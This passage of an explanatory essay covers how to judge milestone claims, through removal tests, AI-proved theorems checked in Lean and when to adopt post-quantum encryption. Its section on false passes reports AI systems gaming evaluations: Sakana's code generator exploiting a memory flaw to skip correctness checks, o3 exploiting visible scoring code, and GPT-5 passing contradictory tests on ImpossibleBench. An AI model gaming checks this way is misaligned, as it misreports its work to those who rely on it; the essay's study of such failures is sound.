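- The experimenters may not use an ordinary computer to turn the problem into a different one first.
- They have to factor ten such numbers.

Scribble could not pass this test, and neither could a random number generator, since it would have to guess a prime of at least 64 bits. But a genuine quantum computer could not pass it for a long time either, because the reasons 21 is so much harder to factor than 15 apply far more strongly to a 128-bit number. The milestone would be trustworthy but very late. Until then, the error rates of logical qubits remain a better guide.

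After the QDay Prize, Gutmann (2026) wrote in *The quantum dog-and-abacus show continues* that he could have got the organisers the same result "for a tin of dog food and a thrown tennis ball".

### Take out the part that is said to do the work

Gidney says that good experimenters not only check that something works when it should, but also check that it breaks when it should. He thinks that leaving out the second check may be the most common error in human reasoning. Adam's experiment was a check of this kind, and the same procedure works for many other claims:

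1. Name the component that is supposed to produce the result.
2. Replace it with something that cannot do the job, and change nothing else.
3. Run the test again, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring.
4. Compare the results over enough runs to tell luck from skill.

If the test succeeds just as often without the component, the earlier success was no evidence that the component worked. This *removal test* can't show that the machine is useless, because the component may still be good at something else.

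The replacement has to let the rest of the system run normally. Random numbers in the right format did this for Lelli's program, while unplugging the quantum computer would have crashed the program and shown nothing.

It also helps to design the original test so that the replacement is unlikely to pass. With 100,000 shots, random guessing finds a 15-bit key 95% of the time, so even a perfect quantum computer could do only slightly better, and its success would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. The organisers could have made the contest much better by allowing only 100 shots. Random guessing would then have succeeded 0.3% of the time, and a working quantum computer needs only a few shots, so a success would have had a likelihood ratio of about 300.

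In an early example from AI, Simon argued that heuristics, or rules of thumb, were the core of human problem solving. He took the success of programs like the Logic Theorist as support. Then the logician Hao Wang wrote a program without heuristics that took under five minutes to prove all 52 theorems on which the Logic Theorist had been tested. So those theorems were a poor test of whether heuristics matter, although people may well use heuristics and harder problems may require them.

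### When an AI system passes the wrong test

With AI, the part to remove is often the ability itself, while everything else that might produce a good score stays in place.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster code for graphics chips. The company reported that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as before. People who tried the code soon found that some of it was not faster, and one measured a program that ran about three times slower than the original. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a way to cheat. A flaw in how the test handled memory had let some programs avoid the check that their answers were correct.

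In one case that outside programmers examined, the test had first calculated the right answer by the ordinary method and left it in the computer's memory. The new program ran very fast because it did very little of the calculation, and the test read the leftover answer and marked it correct. Sakana could have caught this by submitting a program that does nothing, since a pass would have shown that the test was broken, however good the other programs were.

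Here the AI system found the trick itself. Software that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find any flaw in the scoring, even if nobody intends to deceive. This becomes more likely with more attempts, so results from strong optimisation need a stronger check than those from an ordinary experiment.

When a test's questions have leaked, its replacement needs new ones. GSM8K is a public collection of school arithmetic problems that developers long used to test how well language models reason. By 2024, many people suspected that the questions were in the training data, which would let a model remember answers instead of working them out. Researchers at Scale AI therefore wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty and kept them private. They describe the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues,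 2024).

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were better at predicting the text of the old questions, a sign that they had seen it before, tended to drop further. The best models of the time hardly dropped, and even the models that did worse could still solve many problems they had never seen. Leakage had inflated some scores but did not account for all of the models' ability, and measuring its effect required new questions.

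An AI system can also reach a milestone because it happens to get lenient judges. *Toward Better AI Milestones* reports that a program called Racter published a book in 1984. The prose was mostly nonsense about jackals and crows, and the book would probably never have been published if a person had written it. Anyone who had named "a computer publishes a book" as a milestone would have had to count it as reached. An easy removal test would have been to send the manuscript to another publisher without the author's name.

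### How often this happens

Researchers have found such problems in many tests, though the rates vary widely. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues examined several widely used tests of AI agents. One of them, τ-bench, includes tasks in which a customer asks an airline for something the rules forbid, so the right outcome is to change nothing. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The baseline for judging a score of 50% on such a test should therefore be 38% rather than zero.

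In 2025, METR looked for cases where AI models appeared to take shortcuts deliberately. OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (less than 1%) on a broader set. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. By 2026, cheating could determine the whole result, as it did with METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

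*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies Gidney's rule directly. It alters the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means that it took a shortcut. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This figure measures how often the model satisfied the tests instead of the instructions when it could not do both. It does not estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

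The risk that an AI milestone is a false pass depends on whether the system can see the scoring code, whether the questions are public, and how many attempts the developer made before reporting one, so no single figure for how often this happens would be sensible.

### What a false pass does to the odds

We can add these risks to the earlier odds calculation. Suppose again that a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and that a true claim would reach the step 90% of the time. The more often false claims also reach the step, the less reaching it raises the probability that the claim is true.

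| Share of false claims that also show the step | Likelihood ratio | Probability after seeing the step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, where a random number generator or a dog would do as well, seeing the step has no effect.

A removal test can restore most of the step's lost value as evidence. Suppose half of all false claims show the step, but a removal test exposes nine in ten of those. Only 5% of false claims would then pass both checks. If true claims nearly always pass, a claim that passes both again has a probability of about 67% of being true, and the likelihood ratio is ten times what it would be without the removal test. Such a test can take little effort. Adam needed only the published code and an ordinary laptop to run one.

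The removal test works only if the 50% comes from false passes. If half of all doomed projects can really reach the step, each of those projects will pass the test. This happened with machine translation, where a computer without a dictionary would have translated nothing. People judging such a claim need a harder step that a doomed project would be unlikely to reach. For machine translation in 1954, the step could have been to translate a page of ordinary prose that the programmers had never seen, with a bilingual reader judging whether the translation kept the meaning.

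## What a verified AI result shows about the system behind it

A mathematical result can be so quick and reliable to check directly that the claimant's record no longer matters. AI systems produced a long series of checkable results in 2026. Checking them shows that the theorems are true, but we need other evidence to establish what else the systems can do.

### Checking the Jacobian counterexample by hand

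On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939, was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts the post. Alpöge found the answer with the model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the question. Four months after the announcement, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

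The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Subtracting the square of the first number from the second reverses it. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule is reversible near every point, so two inputs close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that the whole rule must then be reversible, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

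Alpöge's counterexample works on three numbers. If u stands for 1 + xy, it turns (x, y, z) into these three:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can put in two different inputs and compare the results.

| Input | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

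The outputs are the same, so nobody can work back from the output to the input. The determinant must also be constant. It is −2 everywhere, which takes a page of algebra or a moment on a computer to confirm.

Finding the rule was far harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a rule this complicated would normally contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which have to cancel. Three polynomials of this kind typically have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

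Tao also explains why the example works. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, which usually has three different roots. Any of the three could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the two factors share no root, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root belongs to which factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near any such pair, but not overall. The remaining difficulty was fitting this into three ordinary coordinates, and Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why that is possible.

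A critic could hardly have asked for a smaller instance, because the conjecture is true for one number and still open for two. A day or two after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and asked for a source. That answer was reasonable given the record up to its training, but two lines of arithmetic were enough to show it was wrong.

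Once a result has passed a strong enough check, its author's record no longer affects whether a reader should believe it. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, then lowers this to 0.1% because its author has shown no earlier steps. If a false counterexample would survive checking by many people and programs only once in ten million times, passing the check raises the odds from 1:999 to about 10,000:1. Without the penalty for missing steps, the odds would be about 100,000:1, so the reader should believe the result either way.

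### How Lean checks a long proof

Most important proofs are too long to check like this. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99% certain it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales announced a project in 2003 to have a computer check every step, and he finished it in 2014.

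When mathematicians check proofs by computer, they now mostly use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

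Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how ugly it is. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, and he called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. By late August they had a version that passed in Lean.

### The statement that was proved

Lean certifies only the statement someone wrote in its language. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can easily write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it is not the Riemann hypothesis. Someone can also redefine whole numbers or addition so that an easy theorem looks like a famous one.

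In April 2025, a reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025) said he had proved P≠NP in twelve papers and verified the proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Another reader opened the main file and found the theorem "P_not_equal_NP : True". In Coq, "True" is a statement that holds by definition, and the proof was the single command "trivial". The first reader replied that he kept the full version elsewhere.

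The mistake is harder to see when the code is longer. On 30 August 2026, the company AIX Global Innovations published a 54-page paper claiming to have solved all six Millennium Prize problems still open at the time, using $59,904 of rented time on IBM quantum computers. The proof of P≠NP supposedly took two and a half hours. Two days later, the company released Lean code so that anyone could check.

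AIX Global Innovations' Lean code passed the usual test for hidden assumptions. PostQuantum's *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems* then used the company's own audit to examine what the theorems said. Four of the six, including those for P≠NP and the Riemann hypothesis, proved only that the conclusion follows if certain premises hold. Those premises contained all the difficult mathematics, and the code did not prove them. Lean's axiom report did not flag them because a premise written into a theorem is not an axiom.

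The entry for Navier–Stokes defined the problem but contained no proof. The entry for the Hodge conjecture, a deep statement about geometric shapes, combined the lists 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. That is the same calculation as multiplying 1,111 by 111 to get 123,321. According to the paper, complete proofs of all six existed, but the package did not present them as its final results.

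Nine days after AIX's paper, OpenAI published its own solution of Navier–Stokes, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), also with Lean code. Someone who asked only whether the code passed in Lean could not have told the two claims apart. The wording mattered for OpenAI too, because its proof concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force, and the official problem allows this only if the force is smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that people kept debating whether the proof, though logically sound, answered the original question.

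The best protection is to have somebody else write the statement, as one of Fortnow's readers suggested in 2025. Alpöge did this with the Riemann hypothesis. He proved a version that was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library, where experts had examined it long before. On 12 November 2026, eight days before he published, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them:

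- The statement in Mathlib is the right one.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case something in the original files was designed to fool Lean. This precaution was sensible because AI systems have learned to exploit flaws in other tests. Two of the checkers have also been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who compiled all 175,187 files, put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero.

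A bad formal statement can also come from a third party. In January 2026, somebody claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem using a formal statement of it from a public collection. The Lean user Tomas Skrivan (2026) looked up the statement and thought it was wrong, because it required an ordinary number to equal infinity. A statement should therefore come from someone other than the claimant, and experts should also have read it carefully.

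### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Lean can't check whether a result is new, so it would not have caught the best-known false claim about AI and mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found papers that already solved them.

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected the claim within hours. He called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", The Decoder reported. "Open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, conceded the point.

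The claim was that the proofs were correct and that GPT-5 had discovered them. A proof checker tests only whether the proofs are correct. Somebody at OpenAI could have checked in minutes whether GPT-5 had discovered them, by looking at who wrote the papers it had cited and when, or by e-mailing Bloom.

Finding those papers was useful, since some of them were hard to find, and it would have been a good result if it had been presented as a literature search. But within a few months AI systems were solving open Erdős problems, so anyone who took the embarrassment as evidence that they would not soon be able to was also mistaken.

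### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In the table below, each result is listed with the time since the one before.

| Date | Result | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | |
| January 2026 | An open Erdős problem | 6 months |
| May 2026 | Nine open Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture | 4 months |
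| 20 July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture | 2 months |
| Early August 2026 | Ten further open problems | under 3 weeks |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | 1 month |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 10 weeks |
| 23 November 2026 | VP≠VNP | 3 days |
| 2 December 2026 | Invariant subspace problem | 9 days |

Lean's official timeline adds a third gold-level system, Harmonic's Aristotle, to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Aristotle wrote its answers in Lean. OpenAI and Harmonic announced the Erdős result in January, but according to TechSpot, some mathematicians said it resembled earlier human work. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), the nine in May came from an agent that proposed proofs and checked them in Lean.

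The unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument. The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Anthropic's five-page paper gives a counterexample that has also passed formal checking.

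Someone who insisted on intermediate milestones would have got their order roughly right: school competition problems, then obscure open problems, then famous ones. In July 2025 this person might reasonably have said, "Show me an open problem first." Six months later somebody claimed to have solved one, and by May the answer was beyond dispute. But anyone who expected each step to take as long as the last would usually have predicted the next one too late. The sequence from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis took sixteen months.

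Earlier steps on the same problem are more revealing. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove this and failed, but in the process it raised the proportion of these points proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, as Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). This result is a weaker consequence of the full hypothesis, which puts all of the points on the line, and it became public 102 days before the proof.

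Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been true of the method behind the August result. Alpöge dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November, when he and Claude combined several techniques (Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*). But the August result was also evidence of what the system could do, which people will miss if they judge a step only by whether its method leads to the goal. A system that could improve so much on decades of human work might soon do more by another route, especially when a better model comes out every few months.

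There was a similar warning before VP≠VNP was proved. One of the ten results in August was a new minimum for the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table. The table has n² entries, so about n² operations is an obvious minimum. The new result raised that minimum by a factor of log log n, which is only about 3 when n is a thousand. This small improvement excited Aaronson more than any of the other nine results (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, 2026). Fifteen weeks later, AI systems proved that no fixed power of n is enough.

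Navier–Stokes had the clearest sequence of earlier steps, most of them by people. The problem is whether an idealised fluid that starts out smooth can develop a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how mathematicians worked towards it through easier versions. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found such a point in a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder. By 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to produce one without walls, using a rough outside force. The remaining step was to do this with friction and a smooth force.

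OpenAI's agents took the same route. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the frictionless version, and some 10,000 then spent 88 hours on the full problem. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about 5,000 agent-hours on the first and 880,000 on the second. A mathematician who knew the field could have seen that the problem was becoming solvable, but could hardly have predicted that it would be solved that week. Buckmaster and Alpöge's AI-assisted result on the frictionless version became public only twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

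In early September, Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Lance Fortnow writes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this hardly caused a stir. Buzzard had set aside five years for the project, and de Moura told Superinteressante that the AI did it in 11 days. The theorem was not new, but the translation was a useful precursor because a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require the same ability to write enormous formal proofs.

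The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, had no comparable step on the same problem. Counterexamples are particularly likely to appear without one, because a single object can settle the question and an almost-counterexample is often useless.

Asking for earlier steps was therefore a fair guide to which kinds of problem would be solved, but it gave a few months' warning at best. The sequence also does not make every remaining problem look close. In September, a reader of Fortnow's post argued that AI agents could explore the path to Navier–Stokes because people had already found it, whereas nobody had a path to P≠NP. Fortnow agreed that the usual tools would not work on P≠NP. The proof of VP≠VNP has since weakened that argument, but a reader can still ask which route from VP≠VNP to P≠NP looks open.

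### From one result to an ability

A verified theorem is much better evidence of ability than the 15-bit key in the QDay Prize, which random guesses could find. Nobody can guess a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Something in the combination of people, models and computers that produced it must be very good at mathematics. What remains unknown is how often it succeeds, at what, and how much of the work the model did. To get from a result to a capability claim, one also needs to know:

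- how many problems the system attempted, and how often it attempted this one
- how the developer chose which results to publish
- what people contributed
- what the attempt cost
- how the system does on problems that nobody selected for it

Suppose a system solves only 1% of the hard problems it tries. If a company gives it 700 such problems, it will solve seven on average, and the chance that it solves at least one is 99.9%. Seven solutions would be a remarkable achievement, and every proof could be correct. But a mathematician who brought the system a similarly hard problem of her own would still have only a 1% chance of getting a solution.

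Such a low success rate matters less in mathematics, because Lean can reject the 693 failures. In a field without such a checker, a user would get 700 confident reports and have no easy way to find the seven good ones. A verified result therefore shows what the system can do together with its checker. It is no reason to expect the same reliability in a field like legal advice, where errors may take years to come to light.

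Some developers have published the number of attempts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Gómez-Serrano added that a specialist might have got any one of the results with a few months' work. Readers can judge what to expect from AlphaEvolve much better from this full record than from a list of its 23 successes.

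Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 719 manuscripts claiming solutions to hard problems. So many results in so many fields could not come from a single problem that happened to suit the system. But to calculate a success rate, a reader would also need to know how many problems the system tried, including those it failed to solve.

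Selection can also happen before the work starts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its new model to work on the remaining Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two. A week later it announced one solution. That is remarkable for a week's work, but the model did not solve the other problems it tried in that time. Several were still open in late November.

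People's contribution is often the hardest part to establish. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the Navier–Stokes story because both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their strategy. The teams also disagree about what happened between them. According to Quanta, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work. The Lean file would be the same either way, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement.

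OpenAI's Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, that the agents produced would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the internal model may have cost more or less to run. That is cheap for a famous problem but far too expensive for the thousands of ordinary questions that mathematicians work on each year. The proof shows that millions of dollars of computing can already solve one famous problem, but not that the system could take over mathematicians' ordinary work at today's prices, though computing tends to get cheaper.

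Performance also varies between problems in ways that are hard to predict from the famous successes. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine published *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a report on elliptic curves. These curves come from equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's *rank* measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit. During the same months, a different AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a neighbouring problem in number theory.

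A fair test of general mathematical ability would be easy to set up. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects open conjectures written in Lean. An outsider could draw 100 of them at random and give a company a fixed budget and a month to run its AI system on them, with no human hints. Other people would have written the statements, Lean's kernel would check the proofs, and the company would have to publish all 100 outcomes. If the system solved ten, its success rate on problems like these would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Some of the conjectures may turn out to be easy or badly stated, so experts should also look at which ones it solved.

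People draw much broader conclusions than this from the recent results. Sutherland once told *Scientific American* that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because we would then have worse problems than mathematicians losing their jobs. After checking the proof, he said that perhaps its most important step "was building a machine that can think", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude but was writing only for himself, said Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

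Much of the evidence supports the claims about Claude. Mathematicians had treated the Riemann hypothesis as the hardest test for over a century, so Anthropic could not have picked a convenient target afterwards. Claude's failure in the summer is public, so readers know it did not succeed at the first attempt. Alpöge directed the search for about six weeks, which is a lot of expert help. But he admits that the proof uses techniques outside his field that he does not fully understand, so he can hardly have supplied those parts.

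The proof is strong evidence that Claude can do original mathematics at the highest level when an expert guides it and Lean catches its mistakes. Sutherland is right if that is what "a machine that can think" means, but if the phrase means general intelligence, the ability to do whatever people can do, the proof supports only part of the claim. The best models still misread simple pictures, and most human work has no proof checker like Lean to reject wrong answers. Evidence for the broader claim would have to come from jobs such as running a laboratory or managing a building project for several months. Outsiders would need to choose the jobs in advance and count the failures as well as the successes.

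## How much proof to ask for when waiting is costly

Testing whether an AI system can run a laboratory would take months, and some decisions can't wait that long. People often act on things they think unlikely, as when a homeowner insures a house that will probably never burn down. The usual rule is that a precaution pays when

probability that the claim is true × avoidable loss > cost of the precaution

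The avoidable loss is the part of the damage that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a company stores medical records, and someone claims that attackers will soon be able to decrypt them. Better encryption would cost $1 million to install and would save the company $30 million if the claim is true. If the claim has a 5% chance of being true, the expected saving is $1.5 million, so the company should install the encryption even though the claim is probably false.

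The break-even probability is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Missing steps still matter, because they can lower a claim's probability below that threshold. In the earlier example, a missing step lowered the probability from 10% to 1% when the claimant worked in the open, but only to 9% when the claimant was secretive. The company should therefore spend the money in the second case but not in the first.

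The company could also wait for better evidence. Suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether the claim is true, and will then pay for the encryption only if it is.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 5% × $30 million = $1.5 million |
| Act now | $1 million |
| Wait a year, with the whole loss still avoidable | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 |
| Wait a year, with $20 million no longer avoidable | 5% × $21 million = $1.05 million |

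Waiting is by far the best policy if the precaution will work just as well next year, but it is slightly worse than acting now if two thirds of the benefit will be gone by then. So people who agree on the 5% can still disagree about whether to wait, if they expect to lose different amounts of the benefit by waiting.

### Messages that somebody has already recorded

With encryption, waiting can do damage that nobody can undo. A spy can record encrypted messages today, store them and read them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time therefore need to change sooner than others. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gives a simple test using three lengths of time:

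- X is how long the data must stay secret.
- Y is how long it will take to move to new encryption.
- Z is how long it will be before somebody can break the old encryption.

By *Mosca's inequality*, an organisation should worry if X + Y > Z, where X is how many years its messages must stay secret, Y is how many years it will take to stop using its old encryption, and Z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break that encryption. The last message sent under the old encryption must stay secret until X + Y years from now, so if the computer arrives before then, somebody can read the message too early. If X alone is greater than Z, this is already true of messages sent today.

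*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives secrecy periods for several kinds of data. In the table below, the machine arrives in 2041. The five-year migrations are illustrative.

| Data | X | Y | Latest safe year to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | 5 years | 1 year | 2035 |
| Records of a patient with 40 years to live | 40 years | 5 years | 1996 |
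| State secrets in the shortest class | 25 years | 5 years | 2011 |

A bank could reasonably wait for more evidence about quantum computers before changing its encryption. A hospital has to keep its data private for longer, so it is already late even if a quantum computer that can break current encryption is fifteen years away. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) concludes that waiting is a decision to expose long-lived data.

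Nobody knows Z. *GAUGE* (2026) shows that when the date is uncertain, the best policy is to migrate once the probability of the machine passes a certain level, and that Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the date is known. The relevant probability is the chance that the machine arrives within X + Y years. A chance of only 2% a year would add up to 13% within 7 years and 45% within 30. Even a sceptical reader of Aaronson's April 2026 post advised people with 30-year secrets to prepare.

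Moving early has drawbacks too. Mosca warned that a rushed migration would be expensive and disruptive and would leave security holes. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to calculate the best time to move. The results differed because the methods used different assumptions about when the machine would arrive, how much to discount future losses, and whether the harm happens when a spy records a message or when the spy reads it.

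### Why Filippo Valsorda changed his mind

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who helps maintain the Go programming language, used to think engineers could do part of this work slowly. He had drafted an article saying that they should replace message encryption at once but could take longer over digital signatures, which prove who sent something. Recording a signature now doesn't help a spy, because forging one is useful only while people still trust that kind of signature. X is therefore zero for signatures, and engineers only have to finish replacing them before the machine arrives.

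In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (April 2026), Valsorda wrote that this advice was now wrong. Google had sharply lowered its estimate of what a quantum computer needs to break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, and a second group had put the figure as low as 10,000 physical qubits. Two security specialists, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, had set 2029 as their deadline, whereas engineers had been planning for 2035. That left 33 months, too little time to redesign internet protocols around the new signatures, which are much larger.

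Valsorda wrote that he did not understand all the physics in these papers and relied on people who did. He thought the question was whether one is certain that no such machine will exist in 2030, and he did not see how a non-expert could be sure enough that the experts were wrong to put the chance below 1%. Even if there would most likely be no such machine in our lifetimes, he thought that would not matter, because users expect much better than even odds of being secure. Cryptographers are used to very strict standards. A reviewer once objected to one of his designs because an attacker had about a one in 537 million chance of succeeding.

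Valsorda is right that a sceptic needs good reason to be very confident. Aaronson's comparison with a small nuclear explosion shows why the records of factoring 15 and 21 can't provide one. But a probability above 1% does not justify every precaution. Valsorda rejected combining old and new signatures because it would take too much time for the extra protection it gave. He accepted combining old and new methods for exchanging keys, where that is fairly easy, because the new encryption might have a flaw.

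Aaronson replied to the sceptical reader that humility means "erring on the conservative side with timelines" for useful applications of quantum computers, but the opposite for codebreaking. He could not rule out a codebreaking machine within three or four years.

Aaronson's positions are consistent even if the same machine could do both jobs, because a 10% chance can be too low to justify an investment and high enough to justify new encryption. Promising useful quantum chemistry too early wastes investors' money, while wrongly assuring people that codebreaking is far off exposes their secrets. In a later post, *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson reported that hardware experts he trusted more than himself now thought a codebreaking machine ought to be possible by around 2029.

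### A warning without the evidence

In December 2026, engineers had to decide how to act on a claim without seeing the evidence for it. US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to new encryption. The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but none of them described the attack.

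The NSA told operators to look for several methods, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves, but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that somebody had probably broken or seriously weakened those curves, and he was already discussing how to replace them wherever he had the authority.

The list is weak evidence for this, because the NSA does not currently approve any of the methods on it for such networks and might have listed them anyway. Other signs were stronger. The NSA now accepted a popular combination of old and new encryption that it had previously recommended against, which suggests it was in a hurry. Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from one of the curves. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that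 Ollie Whitehouse, a senior British official, also told reporters there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use.

Britain nevertheless kept its existing deadlines, 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest. Whitehouse said 70% of British internet traffic already had the new protection. It makes sense for people with different things to lose to respond at different speeds. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but that he doesn't much care whether someone can read his Amazon purchase history by then.

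### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

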